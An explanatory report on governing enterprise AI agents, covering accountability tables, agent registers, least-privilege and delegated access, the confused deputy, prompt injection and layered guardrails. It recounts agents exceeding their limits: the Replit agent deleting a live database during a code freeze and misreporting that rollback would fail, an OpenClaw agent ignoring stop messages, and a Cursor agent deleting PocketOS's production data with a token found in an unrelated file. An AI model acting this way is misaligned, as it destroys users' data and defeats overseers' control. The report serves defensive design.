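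That leaves the owner of the business process, here the billing operations manager. Donna Wilczek, chief product and technology officer at Basware, argues in ITPro that "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". The process owner knows what a correct refund is and can decide whether staff should do the work by hand while the agent is off. The process owner is also the right person to ask when each step looks acceptable but the total does not. Basware sells invoicing software, and it is convenient for any vendor to place accountability with the customer's process owner. The principle is still a good one for the billing agent, because the company itself chose what the agent could reach and how much it could pay.

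The serious objection to naming the process owner is that she may not be able to read the agent's logs or judge a proposed fix, so she would have the duty without much ability to carry it out. This is easier to fix than the other candidates' weaknesses. The company can give her a stop control that works without an engineer, and name a builder who must explain the logs to her. Giving engineers a working understanding of refund policy, or a support lead authority over the platform, would be much harder. For an agent that acts on a business process, the best default is therefore the owner of that process, with a builder assigned to help.

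### One name or shared responsibility

Some experts doubt that the usual way of naming an owner is enough for agents. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reports a 2025 survey in which the journal and Boston Consulting Group asked an international panel of academics and practitioners whether holding agentic AI accountable requires new management approaches. Sixty-nine percent agreed and 25% disagreed. Because the organisers chose the panel, the panelists' reasons are more informative than the percentages.

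Jai Ganesh, chief product officer at Harman International, sided with the majority and said that traditional management systems were made for deterministic machines, whereas an agent needs explicit limits on what it may decide, which data it may use and when it must escalate a case. Companies leave many of these limits unstated for human staff. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank said that supervision designed for the pace of human work can miss an agent's errors. Shelley McKinley, GitHub's chief legal officer, wanted broad responsibility shared between those who create agents and those who deploy them.

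Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at IAG, disagreed that this requires a revolution. He argued that managers routinely delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict, and stay accountable by setting boundaries and watching outcomes. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai thinks calls for new models of oversight are often a way to avoid naming a single accountable human, since societies already govern nuclear power, aviation and algorithmic trading, which are also fast, complex and opaque.

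Ganesh has a point about the billing agent. Nobody would need to tell a new clerk not to refund the same 400 customers twice in one evening, because any clerk would notice. For the agent, someone has to write the rule down and preferably have other software enforce it. But that is a reason to give the agent's owner more duties, which Shah could accept without changing his view.

The main disagreement is between Shah, who supports naming a single owner, and McKinley, who supports shared responsibility. Deloitte sides with McKinley, arguing that no one role or function can neatly own AI outcomes because decisions about them cross business units, technology leaders and governance councils. This probably describes large companies accurately, but it is less helpful to the head of finance, who knows that five departments contributed to the double refund and still has to decide whom to call.

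Nathan Olson, a senior manager at the advisory firm Baker Tilly, offers a compromise in IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025). He would hold the business team that wanted the agent accountable for its outputs and their review, IT for safe use and data protection, and legal and risk teams for regulatory compliance. This is a good start, but people need a specific person to contact when something goes wrong. A company can go further by naming one person for each decision about the agent, while the agent's owner answers for how everything works together.

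### A responsibility table for the billing agent

In the real table, each entry in the second column would be a person's name.

| Decision | Accountable | Who else takes part | Question after the double refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: may an agent issue refunds at all? | Operations director | Finance, support | Why did this task need an agent that acts without a reviewer? |
| Access: which systems can it reach, with which credentials? | Head of the platform team | Security team | Why could one credential pay out 800 refunds? |
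| Refund policy: who is owed what, and how much may go out without a person's approval? | Head of finance | Billing operations, legal | Did the policy set any limit on a night's total? |
| Monitoring: what counts as abnormal, and who finds out? | Billing operations manager (the agent's owner) | Builders, who set up the alerts | Why did nobody learn that the total had passed the amount owed? |
| Shutdown: when does the agent stop, and who may restart it? | Billing operations manager | Engineer on call | How long did it take to stop, once someone knew? |

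The head of finance is both an actor here and the forum that questions the agent's owner. If her refund policy never mentioned a nightly limit, she too should explain that omission, and to the chief executive rather than to herself.

The monitoring row covers the agent's effects as well as whether the software is running. Wilczek suggests watching for downstream signs, such as a rise in queries from suppliers. For the billing agent, the equivalent would be customers writing in about money they did not expect. A support team would see those messages before any engineer did, so the table has to include a way for them to reach the owner.

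Many more people can have the right to stop an agent than to restart it. The support lead, the engineer on call and the owner could all have a stop control, while only the owner decides when the agent goes back to work. This suits an agent that handles refunds, where a needless stop delays customers by a few hours. It is less suitable for an agent that keeps a live service running, because stopping it could itself cause an outage. In either case, someone has to test the control before it is needed. ITPro recommends testing how quickly a company can withdraw an agent's authority. *How the race to deploy AI agents is outrunning finance governance* (Arora, 2026) reports that 46% of finance leaders in the Avalara survey said their plans for responding to AI incidents were untested or unfinished.

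The easiest way to check the table is to assign known failures to its rows, and it is much better to do this before an incident than after one. The stray administrator's key falls under access. So does the batch of refunds that the agent based on a midnight copy of the database, since someone let an agent make payments from stale data. But the version in which the model mistook a slow payment service for failed refunds has no obvious place, because nobody in the table is accountable for deciding that the agent had been tested enough to go live. The company needs a sixth row for release, with the builders' lead engineer in the second column.

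Splitting the decisions could bring back the problem of many hands, with five people each pointing to somebody else's row. The owner's duty prevents some of this. She doesn't set the access or write the policy, but she has to know who does, so the head of finance can always start with her. She also has to object when an answer looks unsafe and keep the agent switched off if a row is empty.

### The agent register

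A responsibility table is useful only if people can find it. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 survey by the software company Asana, in which a third of 2,025 office workers in the United States and Britain did not know whom to contact about an AI problem. Companies also lose track of the agents themselves. In IBM's survey, 70% of the technology executives said teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track it. Among companies in the Vanson Bourne survey that had deployed or scaled AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility into, control over or track of agents' permissions.

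The usual remedy is a register, a single list of every agent the company runs. An entry for the billing agent might contain:

- the agent's own identity, which it shares with no person and no other program
- its owner, a deputy, and the builder who explains its logs
- its purpose, in a sentence that the head of finance would recognise
- what it can read, what it can change, and the credentials that allow this
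- how to stop it, and when someone last tried
- the date of the next review.

IMDA would let a company tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. The human user is the best choice for accountability, provided that this person is the agent's owner and not whoever typed the last request. A department can be dissolved in a reorganisation, and a supervising agent would itself need an owner.

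The register should also list agents as software that someone owns, not as colleagues. Some companies put agents on the organisation chart. *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (SUCCESS, 2026) describes an experiment in which managers at companies that already treated AI as an employee checked its work less closely when it was labelled as one.

A register that people fill in by hand will soon be wrong. Engineers forget to add a trial agent, or add it but don't update its entry when it gains the power to issue refunds. The company can avoid much of this if the platform team issues no credential without a register entry, and each credential expires after, say, 90 days unless the named owner renews it. An agent that nobody claims then loses its access even if nobody notices it. A forgotten renewal can also stop a useful agent on a busy day, so the owner and the deputy both need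 a warning well in advance.

### When the owner leaves

If the billing operations manager moves to another job and the company only changes the name in the register, her successor may receive only the responsibility for the agent.

When an agent changes owners, the new owner needs the stop control and the right to change the agent's instructions, and the platform team should withdraw both from the person who is leaving. The new owner can easily test the transfer by stopping and restarting the agent once, at a quiet time while the previous owner is still available.

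Knowledge is the hardest thing to pass on, because much of it is never in the instructions. The old owner knows that refunds triple at the end of each quarter, that the payment service slows down on Sunday evenings, and that a duplicate check that looks like needless delay was added after an incident that angered 400 customers. A new owner who doesn't know why the check exists may well agree to remove it. The handover should therefore include past incidents and the reason for each limit, and end with the new owner's written acceptance of the agent as it stands. The new owner should be free to refuse, or to accept the agent only with fewer permissions. The head of finance also needs to know about the change so that she calls the right person.

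An agent's owner can also lose part of the knowledge that made her an owner when the engineer who built the agent leaves, if no one else can explain its logs. A good register would list the builder's departure as a reason for review, along with a change of model, a new tool or a new department among the users.

### Agents without an owner

An agent can lose its owner without anyone deciding that it should. A team dissolves in a reorganisation, a trial ends but its agent keeps running, or the only person who cared about it resigns. Many ordinary programs do no harm for years after being abandoned, but an abandoned agent with a working refund credential keeps choosing actions as the company changes. It may apply a discount that ended in June, or follow an instruction to "ask Maria" long after Maria has left.

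ITPro quotes Daria Hvizdalova, head of AI adoption at the automation company Make, as saying, "If nobody’s name is on it, it shouldn’t be running." This rule is hard to fault for new agents, but abruptly stopping one that has been running for a year may do damage. If the agent issues refunds, for example, customers may be waiting for money they are owed, and the people who used to issue refunds by hand may have moved on.

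The company can reduce the agent's powers before it decides what to do. ITPro suggests that where a business can't establish which information or rule lay behind an important action, the agent should lose its independent authority but may still recommend actions or do work that can be reversed easily and at little cost. The same limits suit an agent with no owner. The billing agent could keep finding customers who are owed money and drafting their refunds, while a person in finance sends them. Meanwhile, whoever approved the agent's purpose, in this case the operations director, should be accountable for it and have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to find a new owner or retire it. Few directors will want to take over other people's agents, so they have a reason to ask, before approving one, who will look after it in two years.

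## Which data an agent may read

Taking away the billing agent's power to pay refunds does not make it harmless, because it can still read every customer's invoices. It might show a trainee a customer's bank details, or paste one customer's complaint into a reply to another. Finance can ask for a wrong refund back, but nobody can make a person forget what they have read. (A page that an agent may read can also be wrong, like an outdated wiki at Amazon, but that is a separate problem.)

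### Least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", a rule called least privilege. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine after someone misuses a privilege. If only two programs at the billing company can read bank details and the details leak, the head of finance has two owners to question instead of thirty.

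Access can depend on the kind of question as well as the kind of data. In an example from the same paper, an airline's reservation clerk can book or cancel for any passenger whose name the clerk can supply, but the airline may not want the clerk to print the whole passenger list. Similarly, the billing agent could be allowed to look up one customer by number but not to export all customers.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to start from no access and add permissions, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If someone forgets a permission, the agent fails to open a file and a user complains. If a company starts from full access and someone forgets a prohibition, the agent reads a file it shouldn't and everything appears to work.

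An engineer can read an ordinary program's code to find out what data it needs; one that prints invoices, for example, reads the same few tables every night. An agent investigating a wrong invoice might need the customer's contract, the discount code or the payment log, and often nobody knows which until it has opened the first document. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company can establish least privilege, meaning only the access a task requires, when it can't fully predict an agent's actions. 1Password, a password-manager company, gives the example of a software deployment agent that begins with access to test systems and may need access to production once the tests pass.

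Builders who grant an agent everything it might need give up on least privilege. If they grant too little, the agent may stall, or it may use a stray credential, as happened at PocketOS. A better option is to let the agent's access change as it works. Saltzer and Schroeder called this the "dynamics of use" and thought it at least as important as the rules that stay fixed. They also saw that withdrawing access is awkward, because cutting someone off halfway may disrupt their work, while letting them finish may expose the data. Even after an agent loses access to a file, any contents it has already read remain in the text the model is working with.

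### Whose name is on the request

A system can check a request only if the request identifies who is making it. When a trainee asks the billing agent a question and the agent queries the database, the company can label that query with the trainee's name, the name of a shared account, or the names of both the agent and the trainee.

| Identity | What the agent can reach | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
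| It borrows the user's permissions | Everything the user can open, whether or not the task needs it | The user's name, but not whether the person or the agent acted |
| It uses a shared account | Everything that anyone using the account might need | The account's name, but not who asked |
| It has its own identity and acts on a named user's behalf | Only what both may open, provided that each system checks both | The agent's name and the user's |

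Borrowed permissions are simple to set up because the agent signs in as the user. But an agent that signs in as a trainee to look up an invoice can also open her email and payslips, and one that signs in as the head of finance for the same task can open the company's accounts. The log is not much use after an error, because it records the agent's actions under the trainee's name and she may not know about them. This may be acceptable for a coding agent that one engineer runs and watches, but not for an agent that nobody watches while it works.

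When an agent uses a shared account, the data it can read no longer depends on who is asking, so it may give a trainee an answer that the database would have refused her. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "principal" for whatever receives permissions in a system and call it "the unit of accountability", so an account that twelve people use counts as one unit. The consultancy SPR adds that one badly configured credential can expose every workflow that shares it, and that a company will find it hard to suspend one agent without interrupting the others.

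The third arrangement is delegation. The agent has its own identity, and each request also carries the name of the person it is working for. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and Dissanayaka (2025) recommend using existing identity standards for this, so companies don't have to invent their own. Delegation still takes more work than the alternatives, because every system has to handle requests with two names, and an old database may recognise only accounts. A job that runs at night with no user present also needs a person's name attached, preferably that of the person who scheduled it.

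A log that names both the agent and the trainee shows that the agent opened a file while working on her request, but not that she wanted it to open that file.

### The overlap of three sets

Once a request carries both names, the company can apply a fairly simple rule. The agent may read an item only if the item belongs to all of these sets:

- U, what the user may see
- A, what the agent may ever see, whoever is asking
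- T, what this task needs.

Effective access is U ∩ A ∩ T, where ∩ means the overlap between sets. The overlap can't be larger than the smallest set, so one narrow set limits the damage when the others are too broad.

Suppose a trainee in the support team opens a ticket from a bakery and asks the billing agent why the bakery paid full price in September. The trainee may see invoices and recorded phone calls for the customers in her queue, but no bank details. The agent may see invoices and bank details for all customers, but the company never lets it use recorded calls.

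| Item | User may see it (U) | Agent may ever see it (A) | Task needs it (T) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery's September invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent reads it |
| The bank account that the bakery paid from | No | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| The recorded call in which the bakery agreed its discount | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
| The invoices of a florist in the same queue | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |

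The recorded call might well have answered her question. The rule costs something here, and the trainee has to listen to the call herself.

A company could enforce the rule like this:

1. The trainee signs in and asks her question from the bakery's ticket.
2. The harness sends proof of her sign-in, the agent's own credential and the ticket number to an identity service.
3. The identity service issues a token that names the trainee and the agent, covers one customer, works only at the billing database and expires after ten minutes.
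4. The model writes a query. The harness attaches the token, and the database returns only the rows that the token covers.
5. The log records the trainee, the agent, the ticket and the query.

The database has to check what the agent may read before any text reaches the model. If the agent could read every invoice but was instructed to discuss only the bakery's, the company would have a guardrail but no enforced limit.

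The task set is the hardest to define. If the model decides what the task needs, the limit depends on the judgement it is meant to restrict. In this example, ordinary software takes the customer number from the ticket before the model reads anything. That works for a question about one customer, but not for "find everyone this bug affected". If the agent notices that the faulty discount probably affected other customers, it can report that and stop. The support lead, who is allowed to see more data, can then start a wider task.

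Companies can already buy parts of this. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes in its documentation how to pass the user's details along with an agent's request, so that other services can apply the user's rights without the agent holding the user's credentials. Every agent also has a separate cap on its access, and extra access for sensitive operations expires automatically. AWS puts this at the fourth level of a maturity scale, so it presumably doesn't expect every customer to work this way yet.

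### Where the rule fails

In many companies, users have access to data they ought not to see, but the rule assumes that their access is appropriate. The trainee's account, for example, might be a copy of one that belonged to a colleague who used to work in finance. NIST observed in August 2026 that narrow, short-lived tokens already exist, but that moving to a modern authorisation system does not by itself remove broad permissions attached to people's roles.

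Excess access often did little harm when people had to search for files themselves. A trainee might have permission to open the salary spreadsheet for two years without knowing that it exists. An agent that searches every folder she can open may find it in seconds while answering an unrelated question. The company should therefore review users' permissions before it connects an agent to them, and limit the agent's own access on the assumption that the review missed something.

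An agent's memory is another way around the rule. On Monday, the head of finance asks the billing agent how much a price rise in March would bring in, and the agent saves a note about the plan. On Tuesday, the trainee asks the agent what the bakery will pay next year. The harness adds Monday's note to the text that the model reads, and the answer mentions the price rise. The database could not block this, because the agent did not query it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned half a century ago that anything several users share is a potential path for information between them.

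Separate notes for each user close this path, but the agent then can't apply what it learned from one person's correction to anyone else's work. The company could instead label each note with the restrictions of the data behind it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early system, ADEPT, that gave every new file the highest classification of anything that went into it. But such labels can only become more restrictive. After a few months, most of the billing agent's notes would contain something from finance, and the trainee could use hardly any of them.

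The rule also fails when facts that are harmless separately reveal a secret together. Suppose the company plans to close its payroll product in January and has told only a few managers. Any employee can see that engineers have stopped accepting changes to the payroll code, that no payroll subscription renews after January, and that the payroll team has booked a meeting room with the lawyers for a week. A support worker asks the agent what is new with payroll, and the agent combines these facts in one paragraph. Each fact passed the access check, but the conclusion was not checked because no database contained it.

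Booth and colleagues ask the public, as an open question, how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated and whether the user is authorised to see the result. People could always infer secrets from harmless-looking facts, but doing so took time and curiosity, whereas an agent does it without anyone intending it. Narrow task sets help somewhat, because an agent that can't open calendars while answering a billing question has fewer facts to combine. Even so, a company with a serious secret may have to restrict the harmless-looking facts too for a while.

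### The confused deputy

An agent with its own identity can still misuse its access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives an example, which he calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the company had given it permission to write to its own directory, which also held the billing records. One user named the billing file for the output, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

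The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the user and the company but no way to specify which it was using for which job.

Hardy also asks, "Who is to blame?" The code that produced the output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when somebody later gave the compiler permission to write to its directory. To foresee this, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The same can happen to the billing agent. Its builders test it with access to invoices, and a year later someone adds access to contracts so that it can check discounts. The instructions haven't changed, but a request that was safe before may no longer be safe. The person who approved the new access is at least as accountable for a resulting error as the people who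 built the agent.

Tymshare first let the compiler choose explicitly between its two authorities, but some Tymshare programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify one file and authorise its use. A user who wants output in a file hands over the ticket for that file, and nobody can hand over a ticket they don't have. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents. The trainee's token is similar because it covers only the bakery's records.

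A compiler, however, follows instructions only from the person who runs it, whereas an agent can also follow instructions planted in a customer's ticket (prompt injection). The resulting tool calls still carry the trainee's name. The three-set rule limits what an injected instruction can reach, but it does not stop the agent from following that instruction.

For this reason, a further design rule is that no single agent should have all three of private data, untrusted text and an outward channel. An outsider can influence the model through untrusted text, meaning anything an outsider could have written, and can get the data out through an outward channel, such as email, web access or a reply to a customer. If any one of the three is missing, an outsider can't use the agent to extract private data, but may still be able to cause other damage, such as a wrong refund.

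Taken strictly, the rule prevents the billing agent from doing its job, because the agent reads customers' tickets and invoices, and the company might also want it to reply to them. The company could split the work between two agents. The first reads the ticket and passes on only a customer number and a category from a fixed list. The second, which never sees the customer's words, looks up the invoices and drafts an answer, which a person sends. The company could also keep a single agent and let it read only the records of the customer it is replying to, so that a leak would mostly reveal a customer's data to that same customer. However, builders easily overlook some of the ways an agent can send data out, such as writing in a document that outsiders can open or commenting on public code.

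### What happened when agents had few limits

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested what agents do with other people's data when they have almost no restrictions. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI assistants, using the models Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent had a human owner, a memory that lasted between conversations, access to email and chat, and a virtual machine on which it could run any command. The agents could also edit their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes in good faith and sometimes trying to make them fail.

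The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the request did not look obviously harmful. They ran commands, moved files and disclosed private emails. One gave a person with no authority over it a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. Another refused when asked only for a sensitive number, but later disclosed a longer document that contained it. The agents refused some requests that looked suspicious.

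The agents seem to have judged requests by whether they sounded harmful. Access control depends instead on whether the person asking is entitled to the data, and someone who isn't can still make a polite request for an ordinary-looking file. A company can't fix this by telling its billing agent to obey only its owner, because that agent has to serve the whole support team. The company needs software that checks each person's access rights, regardless of how the request sounds.

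Shapira and colleagues chose eleven cases to describe in detail and also reported several attempts that failed. They say they did not try to estimate how often agents fail. One counterexample is enough to show that a weakness exists, but twenty people trying to break agents reveal little about how often they fail in routine support work. The agents mostly lacked the limits described above, so the study did not test those limits or estimate how much safer the agents would have been behind a database that checked who was asking. It still gives a company good reason not to rely on a model's discretion to protect its data.

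### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not yet settled how a company should do this. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published the draft by Booth and colleagues in February 2026 to find out what a project on agent identity should cover. The draft proposes focusing on agents inside organisations and leaves out systems that only look up documents and answer questions. NIST received more than 600 responses, according to a conference session announcement, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. A separate NIST request about agent security in general drew similar comments. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus in those filings that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

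In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

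These principles support delegation over borrowed permissions and shared accounts. NIST holds that no single measure is enough to address the confused deputy problem, and that a company needs measures including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that don't depend on the model. It also acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples, but in mid-November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) A company that connects an agent to its billing database this winter can use the principles as a checklist but will have to work out the details itself.

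### Who decides

The owner of a mailbox is the obvious person to ask before an agent reads their private email. South and colleagues accordingly treat the user's consent as the main way to authorise agents that connect to consumer services. Inside a company, the user's consent isn't enough, because employees may work with data that isn't theirs to share. The trainee, for example, can't consent to an agent reading the bakery's bank details.

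At the billing company, three parties could decide which data the agent may read: the data's owner (the head of finance for invoices, the head of HR for salaries), the agent's owner (the billing operations manager) or the platform team. The data's owner takes the blame for a leak and gets little benefit from someone else's agent, so she is likely to refuse access too often. The agent's owner wants the agent to work and is likely to ask for too much access. The platform team knows exactly what each credential opens but has no particular reason to know that a discount agreement is confidential.

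It is probably best for the agent's owner to propose access and the data's owner to approve or refuse it. The agent's owner has to say which data the agent needs, for which tasks and for how long. The data's owner decides which users may see the data and whether any agent may. Her refusal stands unless the operations director, who approved the agent's purpose, overrules it in writing. The platform team then issues credentials that give access only to the data the two owners have agreed on. It should also be able to reject a request whose limits it can't enforce, such as "invoices, but only the relevant ones".

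The head of the platform team, whom the responsibility table made accountable for access, remains accountable for the agent's credentials. If the agent reads salaries without anyone's approval, the platform head has to explain why the credentials allowed it. The head of HR has to explain the decision if she approved the access. Surace, a commentator quoted in Enterprise Security Tech, wants a named person to sign off on what each agent can do and which systems it can access. Access to data needs more than one approver, because the person who needs the access should not be the only one who approves it.

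Approvals also go out of date. The head of finance may have agreed to let the agent read invoices when four people in support used it, and forty people may use it now. The 90-day renewal of the agent's credential is a good time to ask her again and show her what the agent has read since the last renewal. Data it didn't open in that time can come off the approved list.

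## Which actions an agent may execute

The billing agent needed every invoice it read, so limits on reading would not have prevented the double refund. The company had nothing to stop the 401st payment. If the agent's instructions had included "never refund an invoice twice", the model would probably have complied on most nights, but a payment service that rejects a second refund on the same invoice would have stopped the batch every time.

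An instruction not to take an action is only a request to the model, whereas separate software that rejects the action enforces the limit whatever the model decides. An engineer can tell which kind of guardrail is in place by asking whether the action would go through if the model attempted it.

### A freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. The project was under a "code and action freeze", so the agent was supposed to change nothing without his approval. Fortune reported that the agent still deleted the records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies from a live database. Huang adds that Lemkin had written key constraints in capital letters, and that the agent had performed well enough for eight days.

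Writing an instruction in capital letters may make it harder to overlook, but the agent still had a working connection to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the platform would automatically separate development and production databases and add a better rollback system and a planning-only mode. With separate databases, an agent that ignores a code freeze damages only the development database.

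The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. After a destructive action, someone should try the restore function before relying on the agent's report of whether it works.

### The layers between a decision and its effect

A company can place guardrails at seven points, from the text the model reads to the data backups. Each has its own weaknesses, and no single team controls them all.

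The builders are responsible for written instructions. These take little effort to write and can express judgements that no program could check, such as "be careful with customers who are already angry". They fail when the model misreads them, gives more weight to something else, or follows a hostile message instead. They can also be lost during compaction, when the harness shortens older text to make room for new text. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails she should delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Her instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting her mail. Willison (2026) reproduces her account, and 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* reports that she called it a "rookie mistake".

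Some builders add a second model that checks each proposed action before the harness carries it out. The agent can't skip this check, so it is stronger than an instruction, but it still depends on a model's judgement. If both models read the same customer's message, an instruction hidden in it may mislead both. The checker should therefore see the user's request and the proposed action, but nothing that an outsider wrote. The checker can also approve an action that looks right on its own, such as the 401st refund in a series. The builders run the check, and the security team should try to fool it.

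Rules in the harness are more dependable because ordinary software enforces them. The builders could make the harness refuse any refund above $100. Coding agents often have similar permission modes, including one that lets the agent only read and plan. These rules can have bugs. The coding tool Cursor markets a Plan Mode that keeps its agent read-only until the user approves. In December 2025, a Cursor team member acknowledged "a critical bug" in how that mode was enforced, according to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent had deleted files and ended running processes after a user told it to run nothing. An agent may also be able to bypass the harness's rules. If it can run any command on a computer, it can send a refund request directly to the payment service without using the refund tool.

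The stop control belongs in the harness too. Yue sent messages from her phone for several minutes telling the agent to stop, but it kept issuing commands, and she had to run to the computer to end it. Her messages apparently reached the model as ordinary input, so they would work only if the model followed them. OpenClaw's documentation now lists phrases that abort a task when sent on their own, and three of her messages match phrases on the list. A code change titled *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* widened the list from "/stop" and single words to phrases such as "please stop". Someone in a panic may still type a phrase that isn't on it. The billing agent's owner would be better off with a button that ends the process and revokes the credential.

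An isolated environment is a separate computer, or a walled-off part of one, that contains only the files and network connections a task needs. The platform team builds and maintains it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway, which hosts other companies' software, lets administrators restrict an environment so that other team members can deploy code to it but can't see its settings or logs. Isolation fails if someone leaves a powerful credential in the environment or a connection to production open. A capable agent may also break out, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

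The platform team also sets the scope of each credential. If a credential allows actions, its scope has to limit operations as well as data, so that a token for issuing refunds can't delete customers. This limit fails if the agent finds a broader token. It also doesn't prevent errors within the scope, such as the 800 refunds, all of which a refund token would allow.

The target system, which receives the request, can refuse or delay it. A payment service can usually recognise a repeated request if both copies carry the same label. But if the model generates a new label for each attempt, the service treats 800 attempts as 800 different requests. The harness should therefore build the label from the invoice number, which stays the same across attempts. This layer also fails if requests can reach the system by a route that skips the check, or if the agent has an administrator's key that can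 switch the check off. The team that runs the target system owns this layer, and for a payment service that is usually a vendor.

Backups can reduce a loss of three months of data to an hour's worth, though they don't prevent the error itself. They have to be stored where a wrong action that destroys the original can't reach them. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted an Australian fund's infrastructure, and the fund's copies in other regions of the same cloud did not protect it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) credits a third-party backup with saving the data. Backups can also be incomplete. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and the backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

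The platform team makes the backups and should practise restoring them, though restoring a backup can't reverse a refund or unsend an email. The head of finance should decide how many hours of billing data the company can tolerate losing.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database that PocketOS kept on Railway. PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account of the deletion the next day.

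1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files.
2. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes.
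3. It sent Railway a single request to delete a volume. The volume's name was the same in staging and production, according to Aquino, and the request destroyed the production data.
4. Railway's interface for programs (its API) carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.
5. The backups that PocketOS relied on were in the same volume and went with it. The most recent copy that Crane could recover was three months old.
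6. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of them. PocketOS went back to the old copy, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.
7. On Sunday, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got in touch with Crane, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes.

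The sources differ by a day on when the deletion happened. Crane's own post, from Saturday, places it on Friday afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* both give 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday.

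Crane had written explicit safety rules into PocketOS's project configuration, and Cursor's own instructions to the model also warned against destructive commands. These guardrails were all text, and Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". (A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a model receives before the user's request.) Several enforced limits could have interrupted the sequence.

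| Step | Layer that would have stopped it | Who controls the layer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides to delete a volume | A harness mode that allows only reading and planning | Whoever configures the agent at PocketOS, with Cursor as vendor |
| It finds a token in another file | An isolated environment with only the task's files | PocketOS's platform team |
| The token also works for deletion | A credential that can change only domains | PocketOS's platform team, if Railway offers one |
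| Railway deletes the volume at once | A delay in the target system | Railway |
| The backups go too | A copy outside the volume, preferably with another provider | PocketOS's platform team |

Any one of the first four limits would have saved the database. One of these, the delay at Railway, would have worked even if no one at PocketOS had foreseen a problem.

Railway accepted part of the responsibility. Abdelwahab, who works there, wrote that users already had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, but the agent called an older part of the API that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and to backup deletion. Cooper told ABC News the cause was a "rogue customer AI" whose token had full permissions. Cursor seems to have made no public statement in the days after the deletion. Leib reports that ABC asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment,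 and Tom's Hardware had seen nothing from either company, according to its article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, or for one project and even one environment within it, along with separate permissions for outside apps. He conceded that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. But as far as he describes them, the narrower tokens restrict where a token works, not which operations it can perform. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database. But if Crane needed to manage the live service's domains, he needed a production token, which could presumably have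 deleted the production volume as well.

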